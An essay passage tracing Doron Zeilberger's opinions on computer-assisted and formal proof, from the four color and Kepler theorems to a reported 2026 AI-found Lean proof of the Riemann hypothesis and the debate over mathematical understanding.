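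The computer scientist Jeff Erickson objected that the point of mathematics was to extend "the boundaries of HUMAN understanding". In *Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 72 and the Author's Response*, Zeilberger replied that the point was to advance knowledge. He disliked the word "understanding" because it was "too human-centric", though seven years earlier he had recommended programming for the sake of understanding. He also called Erickson "a complete ignoramus" in the field, citing as evidence that Erickson had misspelled his name.

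David Eppstein, another computer scientist, asked a harder question: if machines will eventually make human theorems trivial, why won't they do the same to the programs people write today? Zeilberger agreed that they would, but he expected people to have to do some of the programming for another fifty to a hundred years and thought teaching computers was the more efficient use of that time. This answer works only if current programs help people build later ones. Eppstein doubted that programs for specialised counting problems would, and suggested working on general automated reasoning. Zeilberger replied only that one has to start modestly.

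Zeilberger backed down at least once. According to a note in his list of opinions, he removed Opinion 109, dated 1 April 2010, at the request of the combinatorialist Gil Kalai, "who believed that it was unjust".

The style won him readers. Ron Bruck, a mathematician who had enjoyed the Opinions for years, thought that the inventor of such an important algorithm deserved space in the *Notices*. Olivier Gérard, a sympathetic critic, said he would have rejected the essay because the magazine had no room for a proper debate, but that the rejection had helped Zeilberger's cause. The style also made Zeilberger easier to dismiss. DesJardins already supported something close to what Zeilberger would say in Opinion 37, but Opinion 36 did not persuade him. Bauer warned that many people would dismiss the essay because it was too enthusiastic, and Zeilberger admitted in Opinion 37 that being too pushy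 can backfire. Zeilberger selected these few replies, so they cannot show how the wider profession reacted, but they suggest that he gained attention and lost some agreement.

### How the four color theorem was proved

The four color theorem gave both sides a real case to argue about. To prove it, mathematicians replace each country on the map with a point and join the points of neighbouring countries. Extra lines can only make coloring harder, so they need only consider networks in which every region is a triangle. Suppose some network needs a fifth color, and take the smallest such network. A configuration, meaning a small piece of a network, is reducible if this smallest counterexample cannot contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulated network contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest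 counterexample would have to contain one of them, which is impossible.

A point with four neighbours is a simple reducible configuration. Removing it leaves a smaller graph, for which four colors suffice. If the neighbours use only three colors, the fourth is free for the missing point. Otherwise the neighbours are red, green, blue and yellow, in order around the point. If no path of red and blue points connects the red neighbour to the blue one, swapping red and blue along every such path from the red neighbour turns it blue and frees red. If a path does connect them, it forms a loop with the missing point that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. No path of green and yellow points can then connect those two, so swapping green and yellow along every such path from the green neighbour frees green.

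Finding an unavoidable set starts with a formula of Euler's. Give each point a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. In a triangulated network with V points and E lines, E = 3V − 6, so the charges add up to

6V − 2E = 12

Some point must therefore have a positive charge, which means it has five neighbours or fewer. Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that he could deal with all of these points, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in his argument. The case of five neighbours needs larger configurations. To find them, mathematicians move charge between nearby points by fixed rules, a procedure called discharging. The total stays at 12, so some point still has a positive charge, and they must show that one of the listed configurations always lies near such a point.

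Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed this programme in 1976. They used 1,834 configurations, according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), and 487 discharging rules, according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020). A computer took about 1,200 hours to check that the configurations were reducible. According to Appel and Haken, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), a reader checking the written part had to work through 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. Readers later found fairly minor errors, which Appel and Haken corrected in a 1989 book.

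In 1979, long before Zeilberger's Opinions, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can check it for themselves. Nobody could do that with the computer proof of the four color theorem, so he regarded it as a traditional proof with a gap filled by a well-designed experiment. He argued that accepting the result as a theorem meant changing the definition of "proof". Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, since a proof does not stop being one when students cannot follow it.

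Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler computer proof in 1997, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in Coq, so a sceptic needs to trust only the small core of the program that checks each step. This addresses the worry about programming errors, but nobody can survey all the steps of this proof either, and it was never meant to make the theorem easier to understand.

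### Does anyone understand it?

In a public lecture at Princeton in February 2003, the combinatorialist Noga Alon said it would be nice to have a human proof of the four color theorem, because nobody can follow a computer proof and a human one would improve our understanding. Zeilberger answered in Opinion 51 that he already understood the theorem "perfectly". He argued that, apart from routine checking, it has a one-line proof: a certain set of reducible configurations is unavoidable. Anyone, he said, can learn in a few minutes what this means and why it implies the theorem.

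He was right that the outline is easy to grasp, but it explains only why such a set would prove the theorem, not why one exists. Before 1976, experts disagreed about whether the method could succeed. Haken knew more than the outline. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls him saying that he could almost always tell by looking whether a small configuration was reducible, and could easily replace any that failed. Thomas, who co-wrote the 1997 proof, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

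Zeilberger agreed with Alon that people should keep looking for a human proof of the four color theorem, but he hoped they would fail. The theorem was his favourite candidate for a deep result, and a human proof would make it trivial by his definition. He proposed a "sociological test" in which every failed attempt makes it more likely that the theorem is deep. This is weak evidence, because Fermat's Last Theorem, which Zeilberger now called shallow, would have passed the same test for more than three centuries. He was happy to look for better machine proofs himself. *Toward a Language Theoretic Proof of the Four Color Theorem* (Cooper, Rowland and Zeilberger, 2010) restated the theorem as a fact about a simple grammar and proved many special cases by hand.

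Other mathematicians raised Alon's point about computer proofs in general. Lipton reports that at a Royal Society meeting in 2004, Paul Cohen and several other eminent mathematicians argued that the role of a proof is to give insight. Constantin Teleman of Berkeley took the same view in Natalie Wolchover's article for Quanta, *In Computers We Trust?* (2013). If all a mathematician can report is that the computer checked a million cases, he said, "that's a failure of understanding". Zeilberger disagreed, repeating that any proof people can understand must be trivial. But he told Wolchover, "I also get satisfaction from understanding everything in a proof from beginning to end", and added, "that's life". By then he was treating understanding as a pleasure that mathematicians might have to give up.

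### The search for a human proof

In December 2022 David Jackson and Bruce Richmond, respected combinatorialists at the University of Waterloo, announced a proof without computers. *A Non-constructive Proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (Jackson and Richmond 2022) uses a counting argument. If even one triangulated network needed a fifth color, so would every network containing it. Almost all large networks contain a copy of any given small one, so four-colorable networks would be vanishingly rare. It is therefore enough to find a four-colorable family that makes up a fixed fraction of all networks.

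The computer scientist Noam Zeilberger found a major flaw, which he explained in *Noam Zeilberger's comments on the Jackson-Richmond Attempted Proof*. Jackson and Richmond had claimed such a family among all planar maps, including those with loops. A loop joins a point to itself, so a map with a loop cannot be colored so that joined points have different colors. Almost every large map of this kind has a loop, so no such family exists. Doron Zeilberger called for a retraction in *Opinion 185* (2022). He was a critic of rigor, but his case for semi-rigorous proof did not extend to arguments with errors.

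Jackson and Richmond retracted the paper in January 2023, then withdrew the retraction later that year. Their revised version uses networks that a triangle divides into two smaller ones. They color the halves separately and match the colors along the triangle. But the induction covers only networks in the family, and the halves need not belong to it, so the argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2024), in *The Jackson-Richmond 4CT Constant is EXACTLY 10/27*, found a separate error in the value of a key constant. The argument only needs the constant to be positive, which 10/27 is, so this error alone would not have been fatal.

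As of October 2026, every correct proof of the four color theorem used a computer, according to Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. Feghali (2024) offered a 13-page pen-and-paper argument in *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem* and called it his last attempt. *A counterexample for the polar conjecture of Spencer-Brown* (2026) refutes a claim behind a supposedly human-checkable proof that George Spencer-Brown announced in 1976.

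The proof by Inoue and colleagues is the most important advance since Gonthier's. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one place where a network could be simplified. Inoue and colleagues showed that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the network, and that they occur even in "flat" regions, where the charge after discharging is zero everywhere. A program can therefore simplify many places at once, which reduces the time needed to color n points from the order of n^2 to n log n. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) reduced it further to the order of n, the best possible, in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*.

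The new proof uses more than 8,200 configurations, and the computer checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. Inoue and colleagues used a computer wherever the code was easier to understand than a case analysis by hand. This is close to Zeilberger's claim in Opinion 37 that a good program is easier to read than a long human proof. But they wrote the proof so that people could read and verify everything except the running of the programs, and it taught them something about why four colors are enough. So a computer proof can add to human understanding, contrary to what Cohen and Teleman suggested. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) notes that some mathematicians still hope for a short proof that doesn't need a computer.

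## Proof assistants and AI, 2009 to 2026

Gonthier's formal proof answered doubts about the programs used to prove the four color theorem, and Thomas Hales wanted a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture to do the same for his own computer-assisted proof. Zeilberger called Hales one of his greatest heroes but told him that formalizing the proof was not worth the effort.

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/(3√2) of space, or about 74 percent. Spheres stacked in hexagonal layers, with each layer resting in the hollows of the one below, reach that density. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with a contribution from his student Samuel Ferguson. As Avigad (2023) explains in *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding*, Hales showed that if there were a counterexample, a certain kind of finite arrangement of spheres would have to exist. A program listed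 every combinatorial pattern such an arrangement could have. To exist in space, a pattern must satisfy a set of inequalities. Hales replaced these with weaker, linear inequalities, which are easier to compute with, and used a computer to show that no pattern satisfied even those. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of ordinary argument and a large body of code.

In *Opinion 112*, Zeilberger (2010) complained that the *Annals of Mathematics* took many years to accept Hales's paper, and then only "very reluctantly", because it did not trust computer proofs. The journal had accepted a paper by Daniel Biss within a couple of months, and Nikolai Mnev later found a serious flaw in it. This account is Zeilberger's alone, and he wrote it after another journal had rejected a computer-assisted proof of his own. The comparison shows that human refereeing can fail, but it does not help a referee decide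 whether Hales's code is right. Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to verify the whole proof with proof assistants, which he completed in 2014.

### Why Zeilberger opposes formal proof

The *Notices* devoted its December 2008 issue to formal proof, with articles by Hales and Gonthier among others. Zeilberger (2009) replied in *Opinion 94* that the whole activity was a waste of time. He argued that well-tested programs were already far more reliable than people, and that the sceptics whom Hales was trying to satisfy "will never be convinced". He accepted that formal methods were useful for checking software and didn't mind a few showpieces, but he expected the returns to diminish quickly.

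He also had a historical objection. Zeilberger contrasts a Greek tradition, which deduces theorems from axioms, with the algorithmic mathematics of Babylon, India and China. A proof assistant puts the computer to work in the Greek tradition, and he would rather turn theorems into calculations, as Descartes did with coordinates. Take Euclid's theorem that the angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third corner at (x, y), where x² + y² = 1. The two sides that meet there have directions (x+1, y) and (x−1, y), and they are perpendicular if

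(x+1)(x−1) + y² = 0

The left side equals x² + y² − 1, which is zero. The calculation replaces Euclid's reasoning about triangles, much as a WZ certificate replaces reasoning about subsets.

Rob Arthan, writing from the perspective of computational logic, answered the argument about reliability in *Feedback to Opinion 94*. He agreed that computers calculate more reliably than people by orders of magnitude, but "the number of orders of magnitude really matters". He wrote that the designers of Maple and Mathematica had not built them for assurance, so the programs give users no indication of how far to trust a result. Mathematicians who write their own programs may be sure of them but still have no good way to convince anyone else, because reviewing code is slow and finds few errors. The systems Hales was using avoid this problem in the same way as Gonthier's, because only a bug in the small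 core, called the kernel, can let a false proof through.

Arthan allowed for less than total rigour by suggesting that a system could issue a qualified certificate, such as one recording that a result was "proved using WZ as an oracle". This resembles Zeilberger's price tags, since the reader can see exactly which part is taken on trust.

Arthan had the better case on reliability, because Opinion 94 does not explain how an author can pass on their confidence in a program to a stranger. Zeilberger's point about time was stronger in 2009, when formalising a major proof took years of skilled labour, but AI has since weakened it. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a theoretical computer scientist at Oxford, notes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that AI models are now good at writing proofs in Lean automatically.

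In July 2022 Gonthier and Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who promotes Lean, spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Zeilberger (2022) responded in *Opinion 184*. He now appreciated the early formal proofs for having "shut up" people who distrusted computers, though he had once told Hales that such people could not be convinced. But he compared formalising known proofs to Pig Latin, which stops being fun after a couple of times. He thought algebra systems such as Maple were the proper heirs of the algorithmic tradition, and said a talk about using Lean and Coq in undergraduate classes had "truly" scared him. Others also had doubts about formalising everything. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) raised the question for general readers, as part of a wider debate that does not depend on Zeilberger's views.

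### The exchange with Jeremy Avigad

Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had first published his essay in the AMS's *Bulletin* in early 2022. In it he discusses Hales's theorem and other results that relied on computation. One of them settled Keller's conjecture, which says that in any tiling of n-dimensional space by unit cubes, at least two cubes share a whole face. The conjecture is true only in dimensions 7 and below. Joshua Brakensiek and colleagues proved it for dimension 7 by translating the existence of a counterexample into a long list of logical conditions, which a program showed could not all be satisfied. Avigad asked what results like these contribute to understanding.

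He quoted from Buzzard's blog to describe the "conceptual" understanding that pure mathematicians usually want. Some of their definitions take a hundred hours of study to reach. The effort is worthwhile when the definitions help answer questions that mathematicians already considered important. For example, Peter Scholze's perfectoid spaces have helped prove theorems whose statements do not mention them, including some that had been open problems for decades.

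A good definition also conveys intuition. Buzzard's example is a group (a set with a well-behaved multiplication) generated by one element x, with x^5 = x^8 = 1. Students who have just learned the definition may have nothing to say about this group, but an experienced mathematician sees immediately that it contains only 1, because x^15 and x^16 both equal 1 and x is their quotient.

Craig Larson, an experimental mathematician, wrote to Avigad and alerted Zeilberger. In *Craig Larson's Email to Jeremy Avigad* (2022), he argued that society supports mathematics because it is useful. Large companies everywhere use linear programming to find the best way to allocate resources. But he wondered whether the Langlands program, a large project linking number theory and geometry, would ever help with anything except problems its own specialists had made up.

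Zeilberger (2022) was much ruder, calling Avigad a "human supremacist" in *Opinion 182*. He said the essay's case for the Langlands program was circular because it came down to the elite considering the program important. He repeated that the goal of mathematics is knowledge, not understanding, and thought people would be lucky to "meta-understand" the algorithms behind a machine's discoveries. He also dismissed much of conceptual mathematics as meaningless because it deals with infinite objects. In *Opinion 1* (2023), Owen Lynch, an admirer of Zeilberger's Opinions, agreed that much of mathematics is empty symbol-pushing but found it "preposterous" to blame infinity, because people can do useless mathematics about finite things too.

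Avigad replied the next day in *Jeremy Avigad's response to Opinion 182* (2022). He said he thought he had been defending computation against the conceptual point of view, and that a referee had seemed upset with him for misrepresenting that point of view. He had wanted "to describe a common view and explore it". He told Larson that mathematics, like architecture, should be both useful and beautiful. He said he had written about the beauty because nobody needed convincing that computers made mathematics useful.

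Avigad was right about his own essay, because the sentence that most angered Zeilberger, about many mathematicians looking down on experimental mathematics, describes that attitude without endorsing it. The charge of circularity is stronger. Perfectoid spaces partly answer it, because mathematicians used them to solve problems posed before Scholze invented them, but those problems came from the same community. Avigad was hardly an opponent of machines, and by 2026 he was directing Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

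### From two hundred years to "very soon"

Zeilberger predicted shorter timelines as computers improved. In *Opinion 100*, Zeilberger (2009) wrote that computers would completely surpass people at mathematics in two hundred years. He admitted that he could not prove this and claimed only that the existing arguments against it were wrong.

One of those arguments came from the physicist Roger Penrose, who said Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that people can know truths no machine can. Zeilberger replied that Gödel had refuted only David Hilbert's hope of a universal proof machine based on axioms. The computer scientist Avi Wigderson offered another argument, based on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer is no, as most experts believe, a computer could check Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last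 Theorem and still be unable to find such proofs efficiently. Zeilberger answered that Wiles had used heuristics, which people could teach to computers, and that neither people nor computers can solve most problems. This was a good reply, because a general barrier to finding proofs would limit Wiles too and so gives no reason to think a machine could not do what he did.

By 2024 Zeilberger's time horizon was fifty years. That April, the AMS's *Bulletin* published a special issue on machines and mathematics, and Zeilberger complained that none of its articles cited him. In *Opinion 189*, Zeilberger (2024) told the contributors that their essays would soon be of only historical interest. He criticized, among others, the number theorist Andrew Granville, whose *Proof in the Time of Machines* (2023) compared how a community checks proofs with how a computer does. Zeilberger thought such concerns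 would be "laughable" in a hundred years, when interesting theorems would have semi-rigorous proofs at best.

He based this on a result of Gödel's, which he summarised as showing that most short statements have very long proofs. He could not give a reference when a reader asked. The logician Matthias Baaz later identified the source as a theorem about one family of statements, those of the form "no contradiction has a proof of length n". The statements grow slowly with n, while their shortest proofs grow much faster. The theorem therefore shows that some short statements have very long proofs, but not that most do, or that the interesting ones do.

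Granville sent comments, and the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli rebutted the forecast in the *Bulletin*'s second special issue that August. Zeilberger conceded that De Toffoli was "perfectly right" about tomorrow, but he still expected to win "the day after tomorrow". He gave no date, so this version of the forecast is hard to test.

In *Opinion 196*, from June 2026, Zeilberger (2026) wrote that mathematics, like chess and Go, would "very soon" be something people did only for fun, apart from perhaps fifty "grandmasters" who would compete in tournaments. He hoped that computers would be wiser than people and "refuse to waste their time" on statements that interest humans. He wrote that anything even a computer could prove with certainty would be trivial, and that deep knowledge would always be probabilistic.

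### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Five months later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the statement that interested human mathematicians most. The number of primes up to n can be estimated by treating each whole number x above 1 as having probability 1/ln x of being prime. According to the hypothesis, the error in this estimate is never much larger than the square root of n. Up to a million, the estimate gives about 78,627 primes and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, compared with a square root of 1,000.

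Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note. He had found it with the company's model Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his attempts to get readable text from Claude had run to more than 250,000 pages, so he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis.

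Mathematicians checked the code in much the way Arthan had described. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports from his own checks that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that both Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one accepted the proof. The second kernel matters because a bug in the first is the one kind of software error that Arthan's design cannot rule out. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that the Lean community also confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's library, Mathlib.

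On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The shorter edition passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Rubinstein had also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems, but as of 26 November it was not a complete proof. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright.

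The event supports Zeilberger's forecast about what computers can do and his reply to Wigderson, and it came far sooner than he expected in 2009. Andrej Bauer guessed in 1999 that in thirty years computers would do mathematics as well as they then played chess, which looks closer than Zeilberger's guess of two hundred years. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the proof does not show that people have nothing left to contribute. Zeilberger's prediction that nearly everyone will soon do mathematics only for fun is still open.

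His advice about rigour fared worse. In Opinion 94 he had said that relaxing rigour was the "only" way mathematicians would have a reasonable chance of seeing the Riemann hypothesis proved "in our lifetime". The hypothesis was proved in his lifetime, and the proof met a stricter standard than any journal requires. Lean also made it possible to trust a proof that nobody had read. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results had needed a retraction, but none of those with Lean certificates had.

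Zeilberger was right that human proofs can be less reliable than machine ones. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. But the proof Alpöge announced was a formal one, so the comparison does not support Zeilberger's view that ordinary testing of programs is enough.

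The proof's contents are also awkward for Zeilberger. Torres reports that Terence Tao's first impression was that it draws on much of the Langlands program. Zeilberger had called that program boring in June, and he thought an extraterrestrial would not see its point. Goldberg adds that AI models have absorbed all past mathematics, which no person can do. Zeilberger had treated conceptual mathematics as something people did because they lacked computers, but the computer's proof depended partly on it. He could still call the Riemann hypothesis trivial, since he defines anything with a complete proof as trivial, but under that definition no proof could count against him.

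### Understanding after the Riemann proof

The debate that followed was about AI-generated proofs in general, not Zeilberger's claims, but it returned to the objection his critics had made in 1999. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that people can check it for themselves and use its ideas in further mathematics. A formal proof can be correct without meeting this standard. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that the Lean code "doesn't answer it at all".

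Goldberg had made a similar complaint in September, before the Riemann proof, that AI was solving major problems "without adding any understanding". One example was the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1884, which AI refuted in July 2026 with a counterexample of a few lines. Anyone can check the counterexample, so it passes De Toffoli and Duede's test of shareability, but Goldberg thought it taught mathematicians very little. A proof short enough to read may therefore still not add much understanding. Goldberg compared a Lean proof to directions that describe every footstep, which would get a walker to the destination without teaching the route.

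In June 2026, an interdisciplinary group issued the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines on AI and mathematics. It is more about professional conduct. De Toffoli and Duede quote its calls to "adhere to principles of open science" and "affirm the humanity of authorship". Zeilberger, who has listed Ekhad as an author for decades, wrote Opinion 196 after reading a newspaper article about the declaration.

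The best reply to the objection separates whether a theorem is true from why it is true. The science journalist Elise Cutts estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026) that reading the original code would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days. But nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true, because the kernel that checks it is a relatively simple program that people can read. Cutts compares mathematicians to astronomers who used to be their own telescopes and now have a separate instrument. A year earlier, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had taken the opposite view, saying of a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists". It is reasonable not to care about such a proof, but that is no reason to doubt its result.

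An opaque proof can also be a starting point for understanding. Sernau's version cut the code by a factor of more than two hundred in five days, and Rubinstein's incomplete guide had already begun to put the argument into classical terms. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will not be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

Goldberg worries about who will do that work. PhD students train by solving open problems, and next month's model may solve theirs in minutes, so many young people are leaving the field. Goldberg expects AI to dominate problem-solving for about twenty years, after which mathematics will need people to supply new key ideas. Zeilberger would call that view human supremacy. Goldberg also argues for keeping human mathematicians regardless of what machines can do, because the purpose of the research is to advance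 human understanding.
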